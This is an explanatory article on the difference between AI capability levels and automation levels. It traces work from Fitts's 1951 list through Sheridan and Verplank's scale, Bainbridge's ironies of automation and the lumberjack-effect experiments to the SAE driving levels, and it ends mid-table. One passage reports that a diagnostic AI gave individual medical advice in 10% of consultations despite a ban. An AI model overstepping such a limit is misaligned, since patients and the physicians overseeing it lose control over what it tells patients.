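# Automation levels and capability levels for AI systems

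## What a system can do and who is responsible for the task

A capability level rates how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system can perform a task, or how wide a range of tasks it can perform, under stated conditions. An automation level describes how a human and a system divide a task in a given use: who performs it, who monitors, who decides and who takes over. Automation scales originated in research on remote-controlled machines and became widely known through self-driving cars. Since 2023, researchers and companies have applied their numbered format to AI in general, often to rank how advanced a system is. A single number then often represents both capability and automation.

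A system's automation level can change while its capability level stays the same. For example, a language model might draft replies to customers, with a clerk reading each draft before sending it. If the manager changes a setting so that the drafts go out unread, the automation level rises because nobody now checks the replies or decides whether to send them. The capability level doesn't change, because the same model writes the same replies with the same mistakes. Evaluators can find the capability level by giving the system tasks and scoring the results, but to find the automation level they have to look at what people still do in the workflow.

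### Capability, autonomy and authority

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) divides capability into performance, which is how a system compares with people who have the relevant skill, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) The paper rates potential rather than deployment, so a system can count as able to do a job even where law or caution keeps it out of use. Ratings still depend on the conditions of the test. The paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert for the quality of its pictures, but adds that it might be only competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that got the best out of it. How to measure capability remains unsettled.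 *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, criticises existing tests for missing parts of human cognition and for weak comparisons with human performance.

Many writers on AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions with tools, call the automation level an autonomy level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, so the developer chooses the level. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to AI for cybersecurity, instead uses "automation" for machines that carry out predefined tasks and "autonomy" for those that adapt intelligently to a changing environment. By that definition, a more autonomous system is also more capable, which merges the automation and capability scales.

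Authority is what a system has permission to do without asking, regardless of what it is able to do. Workplaces routinely separate permission from ability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, gives the example of an employee who could do a task alone but must get approval first. Permission also varies with the setting. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, describes a machine that can run by itself in a warehouse but does not automatically have permission to do so in a care home, though it is just as capable there.

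A system can become much more capable without gaining any authority. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI for running computer services, grades systems by the strongest action they take without a new human decision. A tool that has learned to choose its own diagnostic queries when investigating faults is more capable than one that follows a script, but if it can only read data, it still has no authority to change anything.

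Oversight means that a human monitors a system and can correct or stop it. Fallback covers what happens, and who must act, when the system fails or reaches its limits. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) points out that Level 3 and Level 4 driving automation differ in fallback, not in driving skill.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

The sentence "the doctor is responsible for the diagnosis" can mean four things: the doctor worked it out, had the authority to approve or reject it, is accountable for the outcome to an employer or a licensing board, or is legally liable, so that a court can award damages if the patient comes to harm. Liability is the part of accountability that courts enforce. When one person does the whole job, all four meanings apply to that person and nobody needs to distinguish them. They no longer all apply to one person once an AI system drafts the diagnosis and a physician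 signs it.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Google. It interviews the patient by text, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to decide between them. It is not allowed to tell the patient its conclusions. A second AI component screens every message and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice. When the interview ends, the system writes a case note with a diagnosis and treatment plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads and edits these, then either authorises the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

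The researchers tried this on 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. Early-career primary care physicians, and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, conducted the same interviews under the same ban on advice. In automated grading, the system's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The human groups were working in an unfamiliar format, and the researchers say the study probably underestimates clinicians. Even so, the system did most of the diagnostic work but had no authority to give patients a diagnosis. Raters also found that it gave individual advice in 10% of its consultations despite the ban, so such limits have to be enforced.

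The physician remains accountable in this arrangement, both by design and, in the United States, because of how the profession is regulated. State medical boards can discipline a physician who uses AI but have little power to regulate the tool itself (Federation of State Medical Boards [FSMB], 2024). According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI* (2024), the federation holds physicians responsible for how they use AI and for the results. No software holds a medical licence, as the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) observed in a letter to the federation, so a board has none to revoke. This leaves a gap in oversight when no physician signs off on the tool's output. In May 2026 the federation announced a workgroup on regulating medical AI, particularly tools that perform clinical functions with little or no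 direct supervision by a physician (FSMB, 2026).

Liability can fall on yet another party. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI as saying that in most US states the care provider is liable when an AI tool errs. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

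The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to change this. In November 2026 it called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended, and for hospitals and vendors to bear the cost when they require physicians to use a faulty product. According to Bettelheim, the AMA argues in part that a system may make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and that the physician may have no way to check it. Some vendors have begun to prepare for a share of the risk. Tanner reports that Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has taken out malpractice insurance. A World Health Organization survey of its European region, cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*, found only four countries with liability standards for errors by AI.

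If a legislature adopted the AMA's proposal, liability would move, but the software, its accuracy and the physician's signature would stay the same. The AMA's framework for clinical AI agents, released on 13 October 2026, also treats these matters separately. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it separates the questions of what function the AI performs, what evidence there is that it can perform it, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. It would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A physician who signs forty drafts an hour without access to the underlying test results would have a lot of authority but little ability to prevent harm.

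### Four combinations

Capability and automation are separate, so a system can be high or low on either. In the grid below, capability means breadth, the range of tasks a system can handle. If it meant depth, or how well a system does a particular task, a pocket calculator would rank high because it outperforms everyone at arithmetic.

| | A human performs or decides each step | The system runs with nobody stepping in |
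|---|---|---|
| **Narrow capability** | A pocket calculator: a person enters every sum and decides what to do with the answer | A thermostat, or a passenger lift |
| **Broad capability** | A frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time) that only gives advice in a chat window | The same model as a coding agent that writes, tests and installs a change without asking anyone |

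A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off, for years, without supervision. Lifts once had human operators, but push buttons and automatic controls fully automated them without giving them any general ability. Both machines succeed because their task is narrow and their surroundings hardly change.

A system's level of automation can also change while its capability stays the same. Feng, McDonald and Zhang imagine an agent that can do very little, because its only tool is a calculator, but that runs continuously in the background of a user's application and works through large volumes of sums unsupervised. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback. The two cells in the lower row hold the same model with different permissions and surrounding software.

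An automation level always applies to a particular task, so it depends on how that task is defined. In most homes, keeping a room at 20 degrees is fully automated, but somebody still decides how warm the house should be and sets the dial. *Defining AI-Native Systems* similarly notes that a human chooses the destination at every level of driving automation.

### Two inferences, and where capability does set limits

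People who treat capability and automation levels as a single scale tend to infer one from the other. They may see a system pass a test and conclude that it now does the job unattended, or see that a person still signs off on the work and take this as evidence that the system cannot do it.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a skill score is easily mistaken for a measure of independence. Morris and colleagues reject inferring independence from skill. They argue that greater capability "unlocks" new ways of dividing work between people and AI but does not determine which one people choose. Even with perfect self-driving cars, they note, people would have reasons to drive manually, for instance in a lesson or a licensing exam.

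Zheng and colleagues give two counterexamples to the second inference, both systems in use at ExxonMobil. They grade what a system can do from C1 to C5 and the autonomy it is allowed from A1 to A5. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is graded C4 because it can plan and carry out the whole repair from a general request, but it runs at A3, under human supervision, because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data downstream. They write that this gap between capability and permission "is not a deficiency" and call it a deliberate governance choice. The other system answers engineers' questions about oil-field operations. It is graded C3 but runs at A2, where it only advises, because installing wrongly sized equipment at the bottom of a well is hard to undo. The capability grades are the engineers' own judgement of how the systems behave, with no published test scores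 behind them, so the cases are better evidence of how a company reasons than of what its systems could do unsupervised.

Both inferences have some basis, since companies tend to hand over work once a system can do it, and they often keep a human in place because the system makes mistakes. But they also keep a human because the law requires a licensed professional, because errors would be irreversible, or because nobody has agreed who pays for them. The human's presence is therefore weak evidence about what the system can do. A long record of success without supervision is much better evidence, though only about that task.

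A system's capability limits which automation levels are safe. In the ExxonMobil scheme, the capability grade sets a ceiling on the automation level. A C2 system may be allowed A2 at most, and a C3 system A3. The ceiling is a safety rule, which a manager can break by leaving a weak system alone with a hard task. The automation level is then high, but the outcome is bad. Organisations can make more automation safe by improving the system, or by narrowing the task until a modest system can manage it, as lift makers did. *ARC* adds that operators should have to produce more evidence the more independence they seek, since a system that runs unobserved can do harm for longer before anyone intervenes.

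Designers often assume that the human must have final authority over the automation. Inagaki and Sheridan, two engineers who study how people and machines share control, argue that this is right in some contexts and wrong in others, because humans also have limited capabilities. The diagnosis trial gives their view some support. The supervising physicians' edits failed to improve the system's diagnoses in 93.3% of the scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. These results suggest that having a physician sign off can establish accountability without improving the diagnosis, though they may not carry over to a clinic, since the physicians were new to the review screen and the patients were actors.

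## 1951 to 2020: scales for dividing work between people and machines, and experiments on them

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on designing a better air traffic control system. The report listed people as better than machines at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general conclusion), and exercising judgement. It listed machines as better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, reasoning deductively (from general rules to a particular result), doing many things at once, and storing information briefly before erasing it completely. Engineers later nicknamed this the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

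A designer who follows the list breaks a job into functions and gives each one to the person or the machine, whichever performs it better. In an air traffic control centre, a computer would calculate when two flight paths will cross, and a controller would decide what to do about a pilot who sounds confused. Comparing capabilities determines how the work is divided, so the designer doesn't need a separate scale of automation.

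This method is weak because the comparison keeps changing. In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan calls the list well out of date because sensors and computers now clearly exceed people in many of the abilities that Fitts credited to humans. Fitts had allowed for this by comparing people only with "present-day" machines. In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected to the comparison itself. He argued that once engineers can describe a human function precisely enough to compare it with a machine's, they can usually build a machine that does it better, so the comparison will always tend to favour the machine. Jordan thought designers should treat people and machines as complementary and ask how each could make the other more effective.

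Designers also had two simpler methods. They could automate everything they knew how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, or they could assign each function to the person or the machine, whichever cost less. None of the three methods involves checking whether the functions left to the operator make up a job that a person can do well. The 1951 report did raise this worry, urging great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they failed.

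### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Numbered levels of automation came out of underwater engineering. In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied teleoperators, vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms that a person controls remotely. Divers were reaching the greatest depths at which they could work safely, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do varied underwater jobs by itself. Sheridan and Verplank favoured a compromise called supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer instructions, lets it act alone for short periods, watches it, and steps in when necessary.

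T. L. Brooks was building such a system, called SUPERMAN, in the same laboratory. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut and entered a short program by pressing buttons. The arm then gripped the nut, turned it half a turn and pulled. If it met more than a set amount of resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. The operator could take control at any moment by pulling on a control stick. Neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes this arrangement, because the person chose the nut and planned the movements, but the computer decided after each pull whether to continue.

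Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed this field in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* and set out a scale of ten levels. Sheridan wrote in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The scale applies to a single decision, such as where to grip a lost object on the seabed.

| Level | Who finds the options | Who chooses | Who starts the action | What the computer reports |
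|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Human | Human | Nothing |
| 2 | Computer | Human | Human | The options |
| 3 | Computer | Human | Human | The options, with one recommended |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Human, who may decline | Its choice |
| 5 | Computer | Computer | Computer, once the human approves | Its choice, before acting |
| 6 | Computer | Computer | Computer, unless the human stops it | Its choice, in time for the human to stop it |
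| 7 | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, always |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, if the human asks |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, if it decides the human should know |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Computer, which also decides whether to do the job at all | What it did, if it decides the human should know |

At Level 1 the operator chooses the grip and may then have the computer carry it out. At Level 2 the computer lists several grips, at Level 3 it also recommends one, and at Level 4 it selects one, which the operator can use or ignore. At Level 5 the arm closes as soon as the operator approves the grip.

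At Levels 5 and 6 the computer picks the same grip and the operator can still prevent the movement. Level 5 requires the operator's approval, whereas at Level 6 the arm moves unless the operator objects. If the operator has fallen asleep, the arm therefore stays still at Level 5 but moves at Level 6. From Level 7 upwards the operator has no say before the arm moves. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the computer tells the operator afterwards, and at Level 10 the computer also decides whether to pick up the object at all.

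The table has no column for how well the computer finds options, chooses or acts. An arm that drops half of what it picks up and an arm that never drops anything are both at Level 7 if they act and then report. The scale also leaves out who monitors the action once it has started and who takes over if it goes wrong.

A level number by itself can also be ambiguous, because later writers reworded the scale. In the version most people cite, from 2000, the computer gives no help at Level 1. At Level 3 it narrows the options to a few instead of recommending one, and at Level 10 it acts autonomously and ignores the human.

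### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages, because most tasks include more than a decision. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so describing a system takes four ratings. The model is also based on the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

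The collision-avoidance system on airliners, known as TCAS, passes through all four stages in well under a minute. It acquires information by sending radio queries to nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitudes, and it works out their distance from the time the replies take. The crew do nothing, so automation at this stage is high; at the low end, pilots would look out of the window. It analyses the information by estimating how soon another aircraft will come closest and whether it will pass too near, again without the crew. It then chooses a climb or a descent and coordinates with the other aircraft so that one goes up while the other goes down. The crew hear a single instruction, so this stage is close to Level 4 on the ten-level scale.

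On most airliners a pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand, so automation is low at the fourth stage, carrying out the action. On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly it, which raises the rating for that stage. The sensors, predictions and choice of manoeuvre are the same in both cases.

Even four ratings leave out how much authority a system's advice has. In July 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, the collision-avoidance system TCAS told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. The crew descended and hit a cargo plane whose crew were following their own TCAS instruction to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Aviation authorities afterwards made it clear that pilots should follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller. This gave the system's advice more authority, although TCAS still only advised the pilots, who flew the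 aircraft.

In the model, designers first choose a provisional level of automation for each stage. They then evaluate how it will affect the people involved, using four criteria: mental workload, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), complacency (checking the machine less because it is usually right) and loss of skill. They also apply further criteria, including how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. If the design fails on any of these, they change the level and evaluate it again.

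Suppose a collision detector misses one dangerous approach in ten. It still performs the whole analysis itself, so its automation level at the second stage is as high as a perfect detector's. A cockpit in which the pilots rely on it alone should still fail the evaluation. The designers could lower the automation level by asking the pilots to keep watching the traffic themselves, or they could improve the detector, which would raise its capability and might make the original level acceptable.

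Parasuraman and colleagues recommended high automation more readily for acquiring and analysing information than for choosing actions. If a mistake could be serious, they advised moderate levels for choosing actions, except in emergencies that leave a person no time to respond. These recommendations depend on how people are affected when a machine takes over most of a task, which researchers had begun studying before the model appeared.

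### Bainbridge's ironies

By the early 1980s many industrial operators supervised computers instead of running equipment directly. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a chapter in a US review of research needs, described a growing number of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". An operator had overall responsibility for a plant that normally ran automatically.

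In a short paper published the same year, *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why such jobs are difficult. Designers automate, she wrote, because they regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient. But designers also make mistakes, which cause operating problems. They also leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, so the person they consider unreliable gets an arbitrary collection of the hardest ones.

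The operator usually still has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to watching. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps, and found that they missed more of them as time went on. Bainbridge concluded from such work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers can add an alarm to detect problems, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.

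Monitoring becomes harder still when the machine is better than the person at the task. If a computer weighs more factors than an operator can, and does it faster, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A company that installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the staff may therefore be unable to rely on the staff to catch the computer's bad decisions.

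Taking over from an automatic system is difficult partly because manual skill fades when an operator seldom controls the plant. The operator also needs to know the plant's current condition and how it got there. Bainbridge noted that process operators used to arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes control suddenly has no time to do this, and the emergency is likely to need more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the largest investment in training.

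The loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009 followed this pattern. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of an aircraft they could have kept flying. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found, among other causes, that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. One accident cannot show how often this happens, and Bainbridge argued from earlier research and ran no new experiment. To test whether people recover less well from failures at higher levels of automation, researchers had to vary the level and make the machine fail.

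### Experiments with different levels

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested levels of automation with 30 volunteers on a simulated control task. They wrote their own ten-level scale, which divided the task into four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each level assigned each function to the person, the computer or both. At the batch processing level, for example, the person generated and selected the options and the computer carried them out. The automation failed several times during the trials, and the researchers measured how well people recovered.

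People benefited most from automation that carried out actions for them, but only while it worked. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well, as Bainbridge's argument predicts. But people did not consistently do worse as the computer did more. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. Letting the computer select the option lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved overall performance only slightly.

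The effect of automation in this experiment depended on which function the computer took over. A scale that combines the functions into a single number from one to ten does not show this. Two designs could be a few levels apart because the computer generates options in one of them, or because it carries out actions in one of them, and these two changes would affect the operator very differently.

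Kaber had found a similar pattern in his doctoral thesis, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*. Thirty people ran a control simulation while watching a gauge. Kaber tested five levels, from batch processing to full automation, and varied how much of the time the automation ran, from none to all. The level substantially affected situation awareness and performance on the main task, but it had little effect on workload, which depended mostly on how long the automation ran. Batch processing, the lowest level, gave the best overall performance.

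Professional pilots have shown some of the same effects. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), twelve of them flew a simulator in which they had to follow a moving target with the controls, monitor instruments and attack targets with weapons. They always did the tracking and monitoring by hand, but the attacks were manual, partially automated or fully automated. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided when to release the weapon. With full automation, the computer carried out the whole attack. The pilots tracked less accurately when they also had to carry out the attacks by hand. But they responded faster to the instruments under partial automation than under full automation, even though full automation left them with less to do. Having one decision to make in the attack may have kept them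 more alert, but the experiment didn't test why they responded faster.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. They ordered the designs in each experiment by degree of automation, which rises when the machine does more within one of the four stages or takes on a later stage. A system that chooses an action therefore has a higher degree of automation than one that only analyses data.

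As the degree of automation increased, people and machines together performed better on routine work. Workload also tended to fall, though this pattern was weaker. But people's situation awareness got worse, and so did performance when the automation failed. These problems were most likely when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Wickens calls this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder.

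A practical rule is that operators are more likely to keep thinking about a plant when automation stops at analysis and leaves the choice of action to them. An operator whose display shows which pump is overheating must still work out what to do, but one who is told to "shut down pump 3" can stop thinking about the rest of the plant. The rule is only a tendency, since Endsley and Kaber's volunteers had better situation awareness when the computer made the selection. The meta-analysis also summarised effects mainly by whether they were statistically significant, so it is better evidence of their direction than of their size.

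The best level of automation depends partly on the sizes of the gain when it works and the loss when it fails. Suppose that a higher level brings a gain *g* each time the automation works and an extra loss *L* each time it fails, and that it fails in a fraction *p* of cases. The higher level is worth having if (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pL*, which means that *p* must be less than *g*/(*g* + *L*). If the gain is worth 1 and the extra loss 99, the automation must fail in fewer than one case in a hundred. The failure rate reflects the system's capability under those conditions, so the right level depends on capability even though the level itself doesn't measure it.

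Bainbridge's argument suggests that *L* may grow as *p* shrinks, because the operator gets less practice in dealing with failures as they become rarer. Halving the failure rate might then bring less than half the expected benefit, unless the company also pays for training. Researchers still find the trade-off useful as a starting point. Johnson (2025), writing about human-centred industry, cites the 2014 results as showing that more automation improves routine work but weakens recovery from failure.

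### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Most participants in the 18 experiments were novices doing laboratory tasks, and Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results applied to experts in complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they had expert operators carry out realistic control tasks with different degrees of automation. The operators worked in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room and how the plant responds. If the lumberjack effect held there, more automation should have helped in normal operation and made failures harder to handle. They did not find this trade-off.

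Experts might plausibly escape this effect. When the automation fails, a nuclear operator can fall back on years of training, written procedures, independent alarms and colleagues in the same room, while a volunteer who learned the task that morning has little to fall back on. Most of the plant's other information also remains available when one automatic function fails. If these protections matter more than the degree of automation, laboratory experiments will exaggerate how much the degree of automation matters.

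Three of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, Wickens, Onnasch and Manzey, replied with colleagues in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They accepted that the study had found no effect but denied that it had tested the prediction properly. They objected to aspects of the simulation, the measures and the interpretation of the results.

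The disagreement is partly about what a null result can prove. A study that finds no difference is strong evidence against an effect only if it would probably have detected one. To do so, it must compare designs that differ enough in their degree of automation, include failures that force operators to take over the machine's work, and have enough participants to distinguish an effect from chance. Licensed operators are scarce and full-scope simulators are expensive, so realistic studies tend to be small. Laboratory studies make it easier to recruit participants and control the failures, but they do so by removing much of a control room's complexity.

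Having 18 experiments on one side and one on the other does not settle the matter, because most of the 18 share the feature that Jamieson and Skraaning object to. The trade-off is well supported for people with limited training on simplified tasks, but neither side has strong evidence about expert teams in complex plants. In 2024 researchers were still arguing about what should count as an automation failure in an experiment. Some pointed out that the automation in many laboratory studies just stops working, which had seldom happened in real airline accidents.

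The people who supervise AI agents today may resemble either group. A bank clerk with a week's training who approves an agent's payments is more like the laboratory volunteers. An experienced engineer who can read the code an agent writes is more like the nuclear operators, at least until the agent produces more than the engineer has time to read. Researchers have begun to run experiments directly on people who supervise agents.

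### Objections to levels, and a defence

Other critics objected to the idea of levels itself. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported on the role of autonomy in military systems. It had reviewed department-funded studies of autonomy levels and found them of little help to designers. Readers often took the levels to mean that a computer takes over a complete task, that a vehicle operates at one level, and that each level is harder to build than the one below. But no single level describes an uncrewed aircraft that might, within the same minute, hold its altitude without help, propose a new route for a person to approve, and leave every decision about weapons to an officer.

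The board advised the department to abandon the debate over levels and proposed that designers examine how people and computers divide decisions at each rank of command, how that division changes during a mission, and the trade-offs of each choice. A commander, a pilot and a sensor operator can each have a different relationship with the same aircraft, and all three relationships may change when the aircraft loses its radio link.

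In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods counted among the myths the ideas that autonomy has only one dimension and that levels of autonomy give a sound scientific basis for planning future systems. They pointed out that people use "autonomy" for both self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A robot on Mars may have a lot of self-directedness between radio messages but too little self-sufficiency to avoid getting stuck in sand. Self-sufficiency is a matter of capability and self-directedness is close to permission, so a single scale of autonomy mixes the two.

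They also rejected the idea that a machine can take over a person's work without changing the rest of the job. When a computer starts to plan routes for a team of rescue robots, the operators stop planning routes but take on new tasks. They have to learn what the computer's plan is meant to achieve, notice when it no longer suits the situation, and find a way to redirect the computer. A scale that moves work from the human column to the computer column leaves out these new tasks. Bradshaw and his co-authors wanted designers to ask how people and machines depend on each other during a task, and to build machines that can take part in that cooperation.

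This criticism is stronger against a planner who treats Level 10 as the goal than against the four-stage model, in which designers rate each stage separately and study the effect on people before settling on a level. But Kaber, who had helped write one of the ten-level scales, later questioned whether even the better models were useful in practice. In reply, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism of the evidence. They suggested that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they wanted researchers to move from artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real control rooms face.

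Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach. He argued that designers can simplify the trade-off model or add detail as needed, and that this answers some of Kaber's concerns. The defence is strongest when a designer is comparing versions of one system. A hospital choosing between software that highlights a suspicious patch on a scan and software that recommends a biopsy can use the stages to describe the difference. The 2014 results also give it a reason to test more carefully what doctors do when the software recommending a biopsy is wrong. The hospital would learn nothing useful by comparing either program's level with an autopilot's.

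Sheridan wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the 1978 paper he co-wrote was never meant to guide system design. In a comment on Kaber's criticism, he wrote that turning such scales into ready tools for designers was difficult and perhaps impossible.

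## 2012 to 2021: the levels of driving automation

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels do not specify who monitors a machine once it has started to act or who takes over when it fails. Both questions became pressing when carmakers planned cars that could steer themselves, because German traffic law required drivers to watch the road and keep control at all times. Before such a car went on sale, someone had to work out whether its driver could legally look away.

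In 2012 the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, by Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, a group of engineers and lawyers. The paper describes five degrees of automation by what each leaves the driver to do. Under "driver only", a person steers and controls the speed throughout. Under "assisted", the system takes over one of these jobs. For partial, high and full automation, the group imagined three systems that do both jobs on a motorway, up to a set top speed. The driver of the "motorway assistant" (partial automation) must watch it constantly. The driver of the "motorway chauffeur" (high automation) may stop watching but must take over when prompted, with some time to do so. With the "motorway pilot" (full automation), the car brakes to a standstill if the driver ignores the prompt.

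Only the motorway assistant complied with German traffic law, because its driver always pays attention. Even this system needed a change to international steering rules, which required automatic steering to switch off at about 12 km/h.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its own scale in May 2013, partly to help states that wanted to allow tests on public roads. NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* has five levels, numbered 0 to 4, and sorts whole vehicles by what the driver must still do. At Level 0 the driver is "solely responsible" for safe operation, and at Level 4 safe operation depends on the vehicle alone. It is unclear from this wording whether NHTSA meant who does the driving or who is held responsible for a crash.

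SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the vehicle industry, issued its scale as J3016 in January 2014. According to the latest edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the committee largely adopted the German degrees, renamed some of them and added a sixth level for a system that can drive anywhere. It also described the levels as technical rather than legal.

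By then "full automation" had three meanings. BASt applied the term even to a car that drove itself only on motorways. NHTSA used it for a car that needed no driver for an entire trip, and SAE used it for one that could drive itself wherever a typical driver could. SAE's version prevailed. After the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent body, had used the six levels in its own policy, the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking described J3016 as the de facto global standard.

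### Later editions of J3016

SAE kept the six levels and mostly used its revisions to explain them. The first edition used "driving mode" for the conditions in which a system works. The term was imprecise and left out many of those conditions, so SAE later replaced it with "operational design domain". The 2018 edition added terms and, according to SAE, further clarified frequently misunderstood concepts, especially in Section 8.

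SAE wrote the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent text. According to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the main changes include a clearer boundary between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for the people who help driverless cars remotely.

ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) was still the latest edition in September 2026, when the British standards catalogue listed it as current but under review. A successor is in preparation. The project began in August 2023, according to the entry of the same title in the catalogue of DIN, the German standards body.

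### What goes into a level

An SAE level depends on how a person and a system share the dynamic driving task, the committee's term for everything a driver does from moment to moment to move a car through traffic. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other people. It excludes choosing a destination or departure time.

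On SAE's scale, steering and speed control count as automation only if the system performs them continuously and responds to events outside the car. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, and ordinary cruise control does not adjust to the car in front. A car with only these two functions is therefore at Level 0, though NHTSA had given both as examples of Level 1.

Watching the road and responding to events on it is a separate part of the driving task. A system can steer well within its lane and still fail to recognise a mattress in the road. SAE accepts that Level 1 and 2 features will miss some events and relies on the driver to handle them.

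Fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches its limits. Either a person resumes driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The car might pull onto the hard shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and call for help. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate functions because a system may be capable of one and not the other. For example, software that drives competently may be unable to find the hard shoulder if its only forward radar breaks.

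The operational design domain is the set of conditions the maker designs a system for, such as road types, places, speeds, weather and times of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

### Levels 0 to 5 as a sequence of questions

These parts yield five questions. The level depends on where the answers stop.

| Question about the system | Answer that settles the level | Level | What the person must do while it is on |
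|---|---|---|---|
| Does it continuously steer or control speed? | No | 0, no driving automation | All the driving |
| Does it do both at once? | No | 1, driver assistance | Do the other job, watch the road and the system, and correct it at once |
| Does it also do all the watching and responding? | No | 2, partial driving automation | Watch the road and the system, and correct it at once |
| Does it also perform the fallback whenever necessary? | No | 3, conditional driving automation | Stay ready to take over when an alert sounds or the car obviously breaks |
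| Does it work only in a limited operational design domain? | Yes | 4, high driving automation | Nothing |
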